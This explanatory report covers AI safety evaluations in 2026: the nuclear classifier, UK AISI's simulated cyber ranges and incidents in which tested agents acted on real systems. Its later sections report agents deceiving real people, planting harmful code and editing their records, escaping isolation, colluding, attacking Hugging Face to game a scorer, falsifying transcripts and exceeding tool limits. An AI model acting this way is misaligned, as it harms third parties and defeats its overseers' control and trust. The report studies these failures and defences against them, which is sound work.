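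Anthropic conceded part of this, calling the results preliminary and saying that real traffic had proved more complex and surprising than the synthetic examples. It also had little choice of material, because both sides had information to protect. The NNSA could address much of the objection by writing new prompts, withholding them until the classifier was finished and then publishing only the scores, so that neither side would have to reveal anything more.

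Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the indicators and prompts are not public. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has made a related complaint about a model that Anthropic withheld from release. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she says that withholding the model suits Anthropic's image as a careful developer while preventing experts from checking the company's claims. She also objects that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates for that model's findings. Anthropic did give a false-positive rate for the nuclear classifier, though from a small sample.

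Secrecy is easier to justify for the classifier than for many other safeguards, because people could use a published list of warning signs to evade detection. The NNSA has no commercial interest in Claude and knows the subject better than Anthropic does, so its involvement gave the project a check that most company tests lack. But that check covered the labels on synthetic prompts, and the public knows the results only from Anthropic. Publishing the number of prompts of each type and the rate of false alarms in live traffic would help outsiders assess the classifier without helping anyone build a weapon.

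A more basic doubt is whether a chatbot adds much to the danger. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to make or obtain and which a chatbot cannot supply, so the classifier may guard against only a small part of the risk. The counterargument is that a government or group that did obtain the material would still face difficult technical problems, and that the harm would be so great that even a little help matters. Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, told Axios in 2024 that testing whether AI could produce outputs posing nuclear or radiological risks was a national security imperative. The answer depends largely on what Claude could explain during the year of secret tests. The NNSA went on to help build a safeguard, which suggests that its staff thought the risk worth some effort, though they may only have been acting as a precaution.

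Anthropic's later documents give the sceptics some support. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in February 2026. It sets thresholds for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons but has no separate threshold for nuclear ones. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still grouped nuclear and radiological risks with chemical and biological ones. The cards for Mythos Preview and the later Claude Mythos 5.1 summarised only the chemical and biological weapons risks. Anthropic may think those weapons are easier for a small group to make, or it may leave nuclear testing to the government. The change doesn't show that Anthropic has switched off the classifier.

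### Adoption by others and the dispute of 2026

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier model developers. It hoped that other developers would use the approach to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The announcement named no company that had done so, and it is unclear whether any has since. A developer that wanted to do the same would need its own classifier and some time from NNSA staff. The method also suits only companies that run their models on their own servers. A company that publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek does, cannot monitor the copies that other people run.

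Relations between Anthropic and the Energy Department were good until early 2026. When Anthropic joined the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI at the department's 17 national laboratories, it listed the classifier among its earlier projects with the department. Claude was also available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and employs nearly 10,000 people, according to Axios's *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

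In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because of a dispute with the Pentagon unrelated to the classifier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Trump gave agencies six months to phase out its products. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology.

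The order did not end all secret work between Anthropic and the government. In June a US official told the Associated Press that one of the company's Mythos models had found weaknesses in classified government systems (Winnipeg Free Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling did not settle the partnership's future, because it concerned military contracts and the NNSA is part of the Energy Department.

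It is unclear whether the NNSA still works on the classifier. Anthropic can keep running it alone because it has the indicators and the software. But newer models have more knowledge than those the NNSA tested in 2024 and 2025, and without the agency's help, Anthropic cannot judge whether the indicators still cover the questions that matter.

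## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

AISI measures how well AI models can hack by having them attack simulated company networks, and it publishes the scores. In December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest network it had built in every attempt that ran to the end. Outsiders can examine these tests much more closely than the secret tests behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier or most of CAISI's evaluations.

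### A research body without regulatory power

AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It cannot require a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or change a safeguard. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's.

Developers give AISI access voluntarily, sometimes before release. Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview, according to Stephenson Harwood, and OpenAI let it test GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before the model's launch in November. Foreign governments may also have some influence. In an October speech, AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the newest models. This followed work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan also told developers not to release systems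 they could not adequately control. He said the government would legislate where necessary, but for now this was an appeal to the companies.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. AISI relies on companies' goodwill for access, and may find that goodwill harder to keep if companies see it as a future regulator.

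AISI's closest partner in government is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their computers. The NCSC helps AISI design its simulated networks, and the two publish advice together. They are also working out how the country should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

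### How a cyber range measures a model

AISI's earlier tests relied on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025 no model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles, and a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. But each puzzle tests one skill, while a real intruder has to combine many. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives other reasons why the institute began building its own ranges: public puzzles were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring defenders use.

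Specialists built AISI's first ranges by arranging computers, services and weaknesses into a chain that the model had to follow from start to finish. The range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The steps progress from exploring the network to gaining control of a first machine, obtaining wider permissions, moving to other machines and taking over the whole network. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it can get in from outside.

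Long chains are much harder than single puzzles because errors accumulate. If a model has the same chance *q* of passing each step and cannot go back after a failure, its chance of completing all 32 steps is *q*³². To finish three times in ten, it would need to succeed at about 96% of steps (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). In real runs, some steps are harder than others and a model can retry, but the calculation shows why a model that does well on puzzles may still fail to take over a network.

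AISI measures both full completions and the average number of steps completed. The average gives credit for partial progress, which is useful when no model can finish. It can also mislead, because a model that gets stuck early never reaches later steps that it might be able to do. In April, for example, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

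AISI repeats the test because the same model's results can vary widely between runs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps of The Last Ones in its best run and 11 in its worst (Bowley, 2026, *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*). The leading models usually get ten runs, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty. A model that succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

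Each run also has a token budget, which was 100 million for The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so its score was a minimum estimate. A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Decoder, a German technology news site.

An attacker would care more about the cost per success than the cost per run. If a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost per success is *c*/*p*. Bowley used this reasoning in April to argue that Mythos Preview was poor value. It needed three or four runs per success, at a total cost he estimated at $2,900 to $3,500, while a human expert could do the job in 14 hours for $1,750 to $2,625. But if the job takes 20 hours, as AISI estimates, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800 at the same hourly rates, about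 as much as the model.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones and Cooling Tower (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By December AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy.

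| AISI's result | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
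| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The spring results were less decisive than they looked. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took across ten runs, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps, only slightly above the Opus 4.6 average. The rise from three successes to six in May may also be partly luck. If the two versions of the model were equally good, the newer one would still lead by that much nearly one time in five by chance. The completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had managed it before.

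In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Capabilities would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

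AISI had said in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It spent five months designing, building and securing a defended range, Zero Energy, with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range represents a company that does commercially sensitive research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and its only instruction is to gain administrative control of the research section.

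The most important change in Zero Energy is that AISI planted no route to that goal and tried to leave none. In The Last Ones, the designers knew a solution existed because they had built one in.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly completes The Last Ones, never succeeded on Zero Energy. The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra has 11 results instead of 12 because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. But 12 successes in a row do not prove that a model never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that about 5% of the time.

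GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Bowley's argument that people were cheaper and more reliable was out of date within the year. At the hourly rates he used in April, $168 would pay a human expert for about an hour.

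The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Much of an organisation's security consists of closing known routes, which protects less well against an attacker that can work out new ones.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said that the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer. Once a model solves a range every time, the range can no longer measure improvements in that model's success rate, although the two Astra models still differ in time and cost. The range took experts five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times for about $2,000 in total, if the average run cost about as much as the median one.

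### How closely Zero Energy resembles a real company

AISI concluded that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, by routes that nobody had planted, and that this was a rapid advance since April. It did not say that they could break into any well-defended company, and it listed many differences between the range and a real network.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. In OpenAI's own tests, the released version of Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying, and if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But one answer is not enough for a whole intrusion, which requires the model to keep cooperating for hours while OpenAI monitors the account. The safeguards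 therefore probably stop most people from repeating AISI's result with the public product. They would not help if someone stole the model, or if another developer released an equally capable one without them.

The second possibility is more likely because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. On The Last Ones, open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months. If the gap were the same on Zero Energy, an open model might solve it by mid-2027. However, AISI cautioned that it could not predict from this comparison whether open models would repeat the jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

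Zero Energy's protective software ran automatically, but it also had no security team, human or AI, to watch for intruders or respond to them. The median attack by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted most of a day, which would give a well-staffed bank some time to notice and stop it. Some evidence suggests that these models are not especially good at staying hidden. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, gave GPT-6 Astra a set of evasion tasks, and the model scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% both for attacking networks and for finding and exploiting flaws. A good security team might therefore catch a model that Zero Energy's automatic defences did not stop. Many small organisations have no such team, so the range may be fairly realistic for them in this respect.

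Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations tested different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Zero Energy lacked one of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work properly in the simulation, and its software was missing updates from September 2026 onwards. It may have been harder to attack than most company networks but easier than Irregular's toughest targets.

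The most awkward caveat is that a mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines on the outside. AISI had meant them to work their way in, so the result gives little evidence about whether they could have. The mistake also means that Zero Energy did contain an easy opening, though an unintended one.

The error does not explain the whole result, because the models still had to defeat hardened services after reaching the internal systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's control, failed every time. The error may even make the range more realistic, since real networks are full of mistakes. Specialists spent five months on this range and the national cyber agency reviewed it, yet they still missed a serious fault, so an ordinary company with fewer experts and a larger network has probably missed several.

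Other simplifications made the models' task easier or harder, and their combined effect is difficult to estimate. The range was small and had no real users, whom an attacker might trick or who might notice something odd. It also lacked the old, half-forgotten systems that often give intruders a way in. It ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security. The models' goal was only to take control of a research network, not to steal its contents or shut down a business. AISI thought that better tools, a larger budget or guidance from a skilled person could improve the models' performance, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

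The result is therefore a serious warning for organisations with reasonable defences but little monitoring. It is less informative about those that monitor their networks around the clock. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that all of the attacks it had seen used familiar weaknesses. The attackers often used cheap open models. For many victims, The Last Ones still represents the danger better than Zero Energy does.

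### How the results reached OpenAI, the NCSC and ministers

OpenAI rates the hacking ability of its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of voluntary rules for managing severe risks. A model reaches the highest level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions, according to OpenAI:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help
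- it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch. AISI said its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

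Zero Energy is mainly evidence about the second condition, because the models received a goal but no instructions and devised new techniques against a hardened target. One simulated network with a setup error cannot establish the first condition, which concerns many real systems. AISI's support is still useful, because OpenAI would otherwise be the only judge of a rating it gives its own products. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the launch, so OpenAI could have had at least some of the results when it settled on the rating, but it is unclear how much they influenced the decision. The rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model with safeguards.

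On 1 December, the day AISI published its report, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that progress in frontier models had changed the risks they face. It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised them to reassess their risks, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates quickly, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). After the Mythos Preview tests in April, AISI had recommended the basics: regular updates, strong access controls, secure settings and good records of activity. The newer advice puts more weight on speed. Reducing exposure to the internet is sensible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from other sources, because the setup error let the models skip Zero Energy's outer defences.

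Most organisations can ignore the NCSC's guidance, but the government can act on AISI's findings more easily in its own systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs with AISI's parent department, cites the institute's evaluations in *When AI Leaves the Lab*, its account of using frontier models for defence. Two pilot projects helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses across government, and in October ministers decided to extend the work. Britain's financial regulators have responded separately.

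On 29 November, AISI's directors wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). His office published the letter the next day, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament. Burnham told them that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI had said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nothing reliably proves they will work on more powerful systems. These concerns go beyond simulated break-ins and include the possibility of AI agents acting on their own, which has happened in some of AISI's tests. The Zero Energy report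 came out the day after Burnham spoke. AISI had finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra more than two weeks earlier, so he may already have known the result.

AISI published the Zero Energy results under its own name, with a technical report that describes the test's faults at length. It had more freedom to publish than CAISI, which officials had told in June to pause its public reports. But AISI is part of a government department, so ministers could presumably restrict it too. AISI also waited to publish until OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and it is unclear whether OpenAI could have objected to anything in the report.

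OpenAI had little reason to object, because the findings matched a rating it had already announced. A report that contradicted a developer's rating would put more strain on a voluntary arrangement. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models.

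## Tests in which AI agents acted against real people and systems

In July 2026, a few months before the Zero Energy tests, AI agents that AISI was evaluating tried to deceive real people on the internet. An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing also broke into another company's servers, and Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had entered real systems during tests at a partner organisation. All these tests were meant to measure hacking ability on artificial targets.

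### What the agents did in AISI's test

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a test comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, to measure the models' full abilities. It also connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI says both choices were common practice in frontier AI testing.

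In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, but that figure is a poor guide to how often it would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the misbehavior came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up, so the affected runs were not independent.

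In the most serious case, the agent tried to add harmful code to a public open-source project, whose software anyone may use. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the agent seems to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its task. It invented people to vouch for its code and contacted real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful programs. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look innocent.

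A human reviewer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only on an isolated system. AISI found no real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

AISI is unsure whether the agent understood that these people were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent think the task had no legitimate solution, which may have led it to try illegitimate ones. But in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went outside the test. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, because AISI had not thought this clearly necessary for models trained to behave well.

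Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters. AISI said it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. It had better reason to reconsider than most testers, because by May it had found on its own test ranges that a Claude model could take over a simulated company network.

### AISI's response

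On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the harmful code it had proposed. AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

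AISI also cut off internal access to its most capable models. Later that day it disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the authorities, including the NCSC, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Over the following days, staff searched the records of all 122 runs with automated tools and read the important parts themselves.

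Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, the website that hosts the open-source project. GitHub suspended the agent's account, removed what the agent had left behind and helped notify affected users, according to the law firm Lowenstein. AISI contacted other affected parties itself and planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

AISI acted quickly once it had the alert and published its account a week later, but its detection was weak. The activity had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran.

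### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

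In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

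Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not be exploited. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this. The agents looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They believed it would check whether they had reached the answer honestly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

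Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. About 7% of the transcripts examined also contained passages that agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. Safety tests are harder to trust when agents can falsify their own transcripts.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing, according to KQED. Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted (cited in Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

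The investigators had unusually good access but little time. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they relied on AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also concede that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about the text. Their report is good evidence of how the agents they investigated behaved, but it is not an audit of OpenAI's conduct, because the company's own investigation and planned repairs were outside its scope.

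### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber evaluations. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

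The search had missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August the company found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access, and found nothing else as serious. It notified everyone affected, but it didn't learn of the January case until at least six months after it happened.

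A milder set of cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching restricted data and getting round limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. However, some of the behaviour took place during ordinary internal use, so better test environments alone would not have prevented all of it.

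### Why realistic tests are dangerous

The three serious sets of incidents had different technical causes.

| Tester | Internet connection | What the agents knew about the limits | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open on purpose | No instructions about conduct online | Security alert on the fourth day |
| OpenAI | Closed, but the agents broke out | They recognised that the attack was out of scope | After Hugging Face had stopped the attack |
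| Anthropic's partner | Open by mistake | A false statement that there was no internet | Search of old transcripts |

A capability evaluation is most informative when its conditions resemble a real attack, with working tools, a difficult goal, plenty of time and no filters. Those conditions also make the model more likely to do damage if it escapes the test environment or mistakes a real system for part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out the further problem that cyber tests reward models for being persistent and for finding ways around obstacles.

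Testers also run these evaluations many thousands of times, so rare failures add up. If each run has a chance *p* of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. At that rate, 10,000 runs would have about a 19% chance of causing at least one incident, and 100,000 runs would have about an 88% chance. The rate for agents with a working connection was probably higher, because the 141,000 included every transcript in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access. In AISI's test, where every agent was meant to have access, one run in 12 went wrong.

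Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that two faults in the models combined with a misleading set-up. The first fault is motivated reasoning. Claude may have interpreted evidence of a real connection so that it could keep believing it was in a simulation. The second is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Clearer instructions would help with the first, since a model that has been told a system is real is less likely to persuade itself otherwise. Recklessness is harder to fix without changing the model, because it probably comes from training.

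Anthropic tested that idea by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. It then ran the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. Another AI model generated the response to every action, so no real system could be affected. In these simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. Such simulations let researchers study dangerous behaviour safely, but the results may not carry over to real conditions, especially if the model suspects it is in a simulation.

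### Remedies and what they cost

The most obvious remedy is to run tests on a closed network. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to use an isolated environment that connects only to the model, and to check the isolation before each evaluation. Isolation makes tests less realistic because agents cannot download tools they turn out to need. Testers must install everything beforehand, and a low score may only mean that something was missing. AISI instead requires staff to justify internet access each time, and is building controls that let through only some traffic. This preserves more of the test's value but is riskier than full isolation.

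A closed network can also fail to contain the agents being tested, as OpenAI's did when its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model spend a long time trying to escape before the main evaluation, under close supervision and without internet access. This could take up much of the available time when a developer gives outside testers only a week with a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

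Explicit limits take much less work. Anthropic wants every prompt to name the permitted targets and actions, and to give limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of claims that may prove false ("you have no internet access"). But written limits work only if the model follows them, and OpenAI's agents exceeded their task despite recognizing that they were doing so. Limits also change what the test measures. Testers who forbid deception learn less about whether the model would deceive people without that instruction, which was the subject of AISI's most important discovery in July.

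Impossible tasks contributed to both the AISI and the OpenAI incidents, so Anthropic and AISI now want testers to confirm that each task can be solved. This takes expert time, and it can be hard to tell whether a software flaw is exploitable. The check also conflicts with the best way of testing the strongest models, which is to set a goal without planting a route to it. AISI built Zero Energy this way, so its designers had no intended solution to check.

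Live monitoring gives testers a chance to step in. Anthropic's system looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. By the arithmetic above, a monitor that stopped nine incidents in ten would cut the risk over 10,000 runs from 19% to about 2%. But monitoring needs computing power and staff who can respond at any hour, and each false alarm ends a valid run and may lower the model's score. Outside testers also need to see the model's reasoning, which developers guard closely. For commercial reasons, OpenAI limited the METR investigators to 30 direct quotations from its agents' reasoning.

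A stop procedure sets out in advance who may end a test and what else must stop with it. AISI's procedure worked within an hour, but it halted related evaluations and cut staff off from the models they were studying. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Such delays hurt a company that is racing competitors, so a procedure that depends on someone's decision in the moment may fail when it is most needed, and a rule that ends the run automatically is safer.

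Notifying victims is less demanding, but testers can do it only if they know whom their agents affected. To find out, they need complete records and sometimes have to search through millions of them, as Anthropic did. Notification can also delay publication and limit what a tester may reveal. In October Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Prompt notice still matters more than a full public account, because an organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot check what else the agent touched.

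Anthropic's experience suggests that testers need several of these protections at once. The company admits it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but in that effort it overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones.

### Consequences for trust

Anthropic's new request to "every organization" that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards seems to include government bodies such as AISI and CAISI. When a test needs internet access, Anthropic wants to work out with the tester whether they can reliably stop a run that goes too far. This is reasonable after the incidents, but it gives a company more influence over how governments examine its products. Governments still had access to models without safeguards after the incidents, as when OpenAI let AISI test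 GPT-6.2 Astra that way in November.

In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live web access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). While the suspension lasts, the company will learn less about how Claude behaves on real websites, where many customers use it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called it "mind-blowing" that the agents had carried out the intrusion on their own. Defense One (2026) reports that when his engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to work out what had happened, OpenAI's safeguards against misuse blocked them, so they turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Safeguards that block victims as well as attackers can slow the response to an incident. A developer could reduce this problem by arranging access for affected organisations in advance.

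Some commentators suspected that the companies were using the incidents to advertise how powerful their models were, according to Out-Law. The legal trouble that followed and the fact that Hugging Face detected the attack independently both count against this. METR called on developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings, The Decoder reported.

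US states responded more forcefully. In August a coalition of state attorneys general, including Iowa's Brenna Bird, demanded more transparency from OpenAI. Alabama then opened its own investigation and issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and of making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

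*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Some of the public evidence supports him. OpenAI itself described one of the models in the ExploitGym runs, an internal one, as highly persistent, and there had been earlier incidents during training. In OpenAI's favour, it had tried to isolate the agents, and they got out through an unknown flaw. The case may depend on whether a careful company would have relied on isolation without also monitoring the agents.

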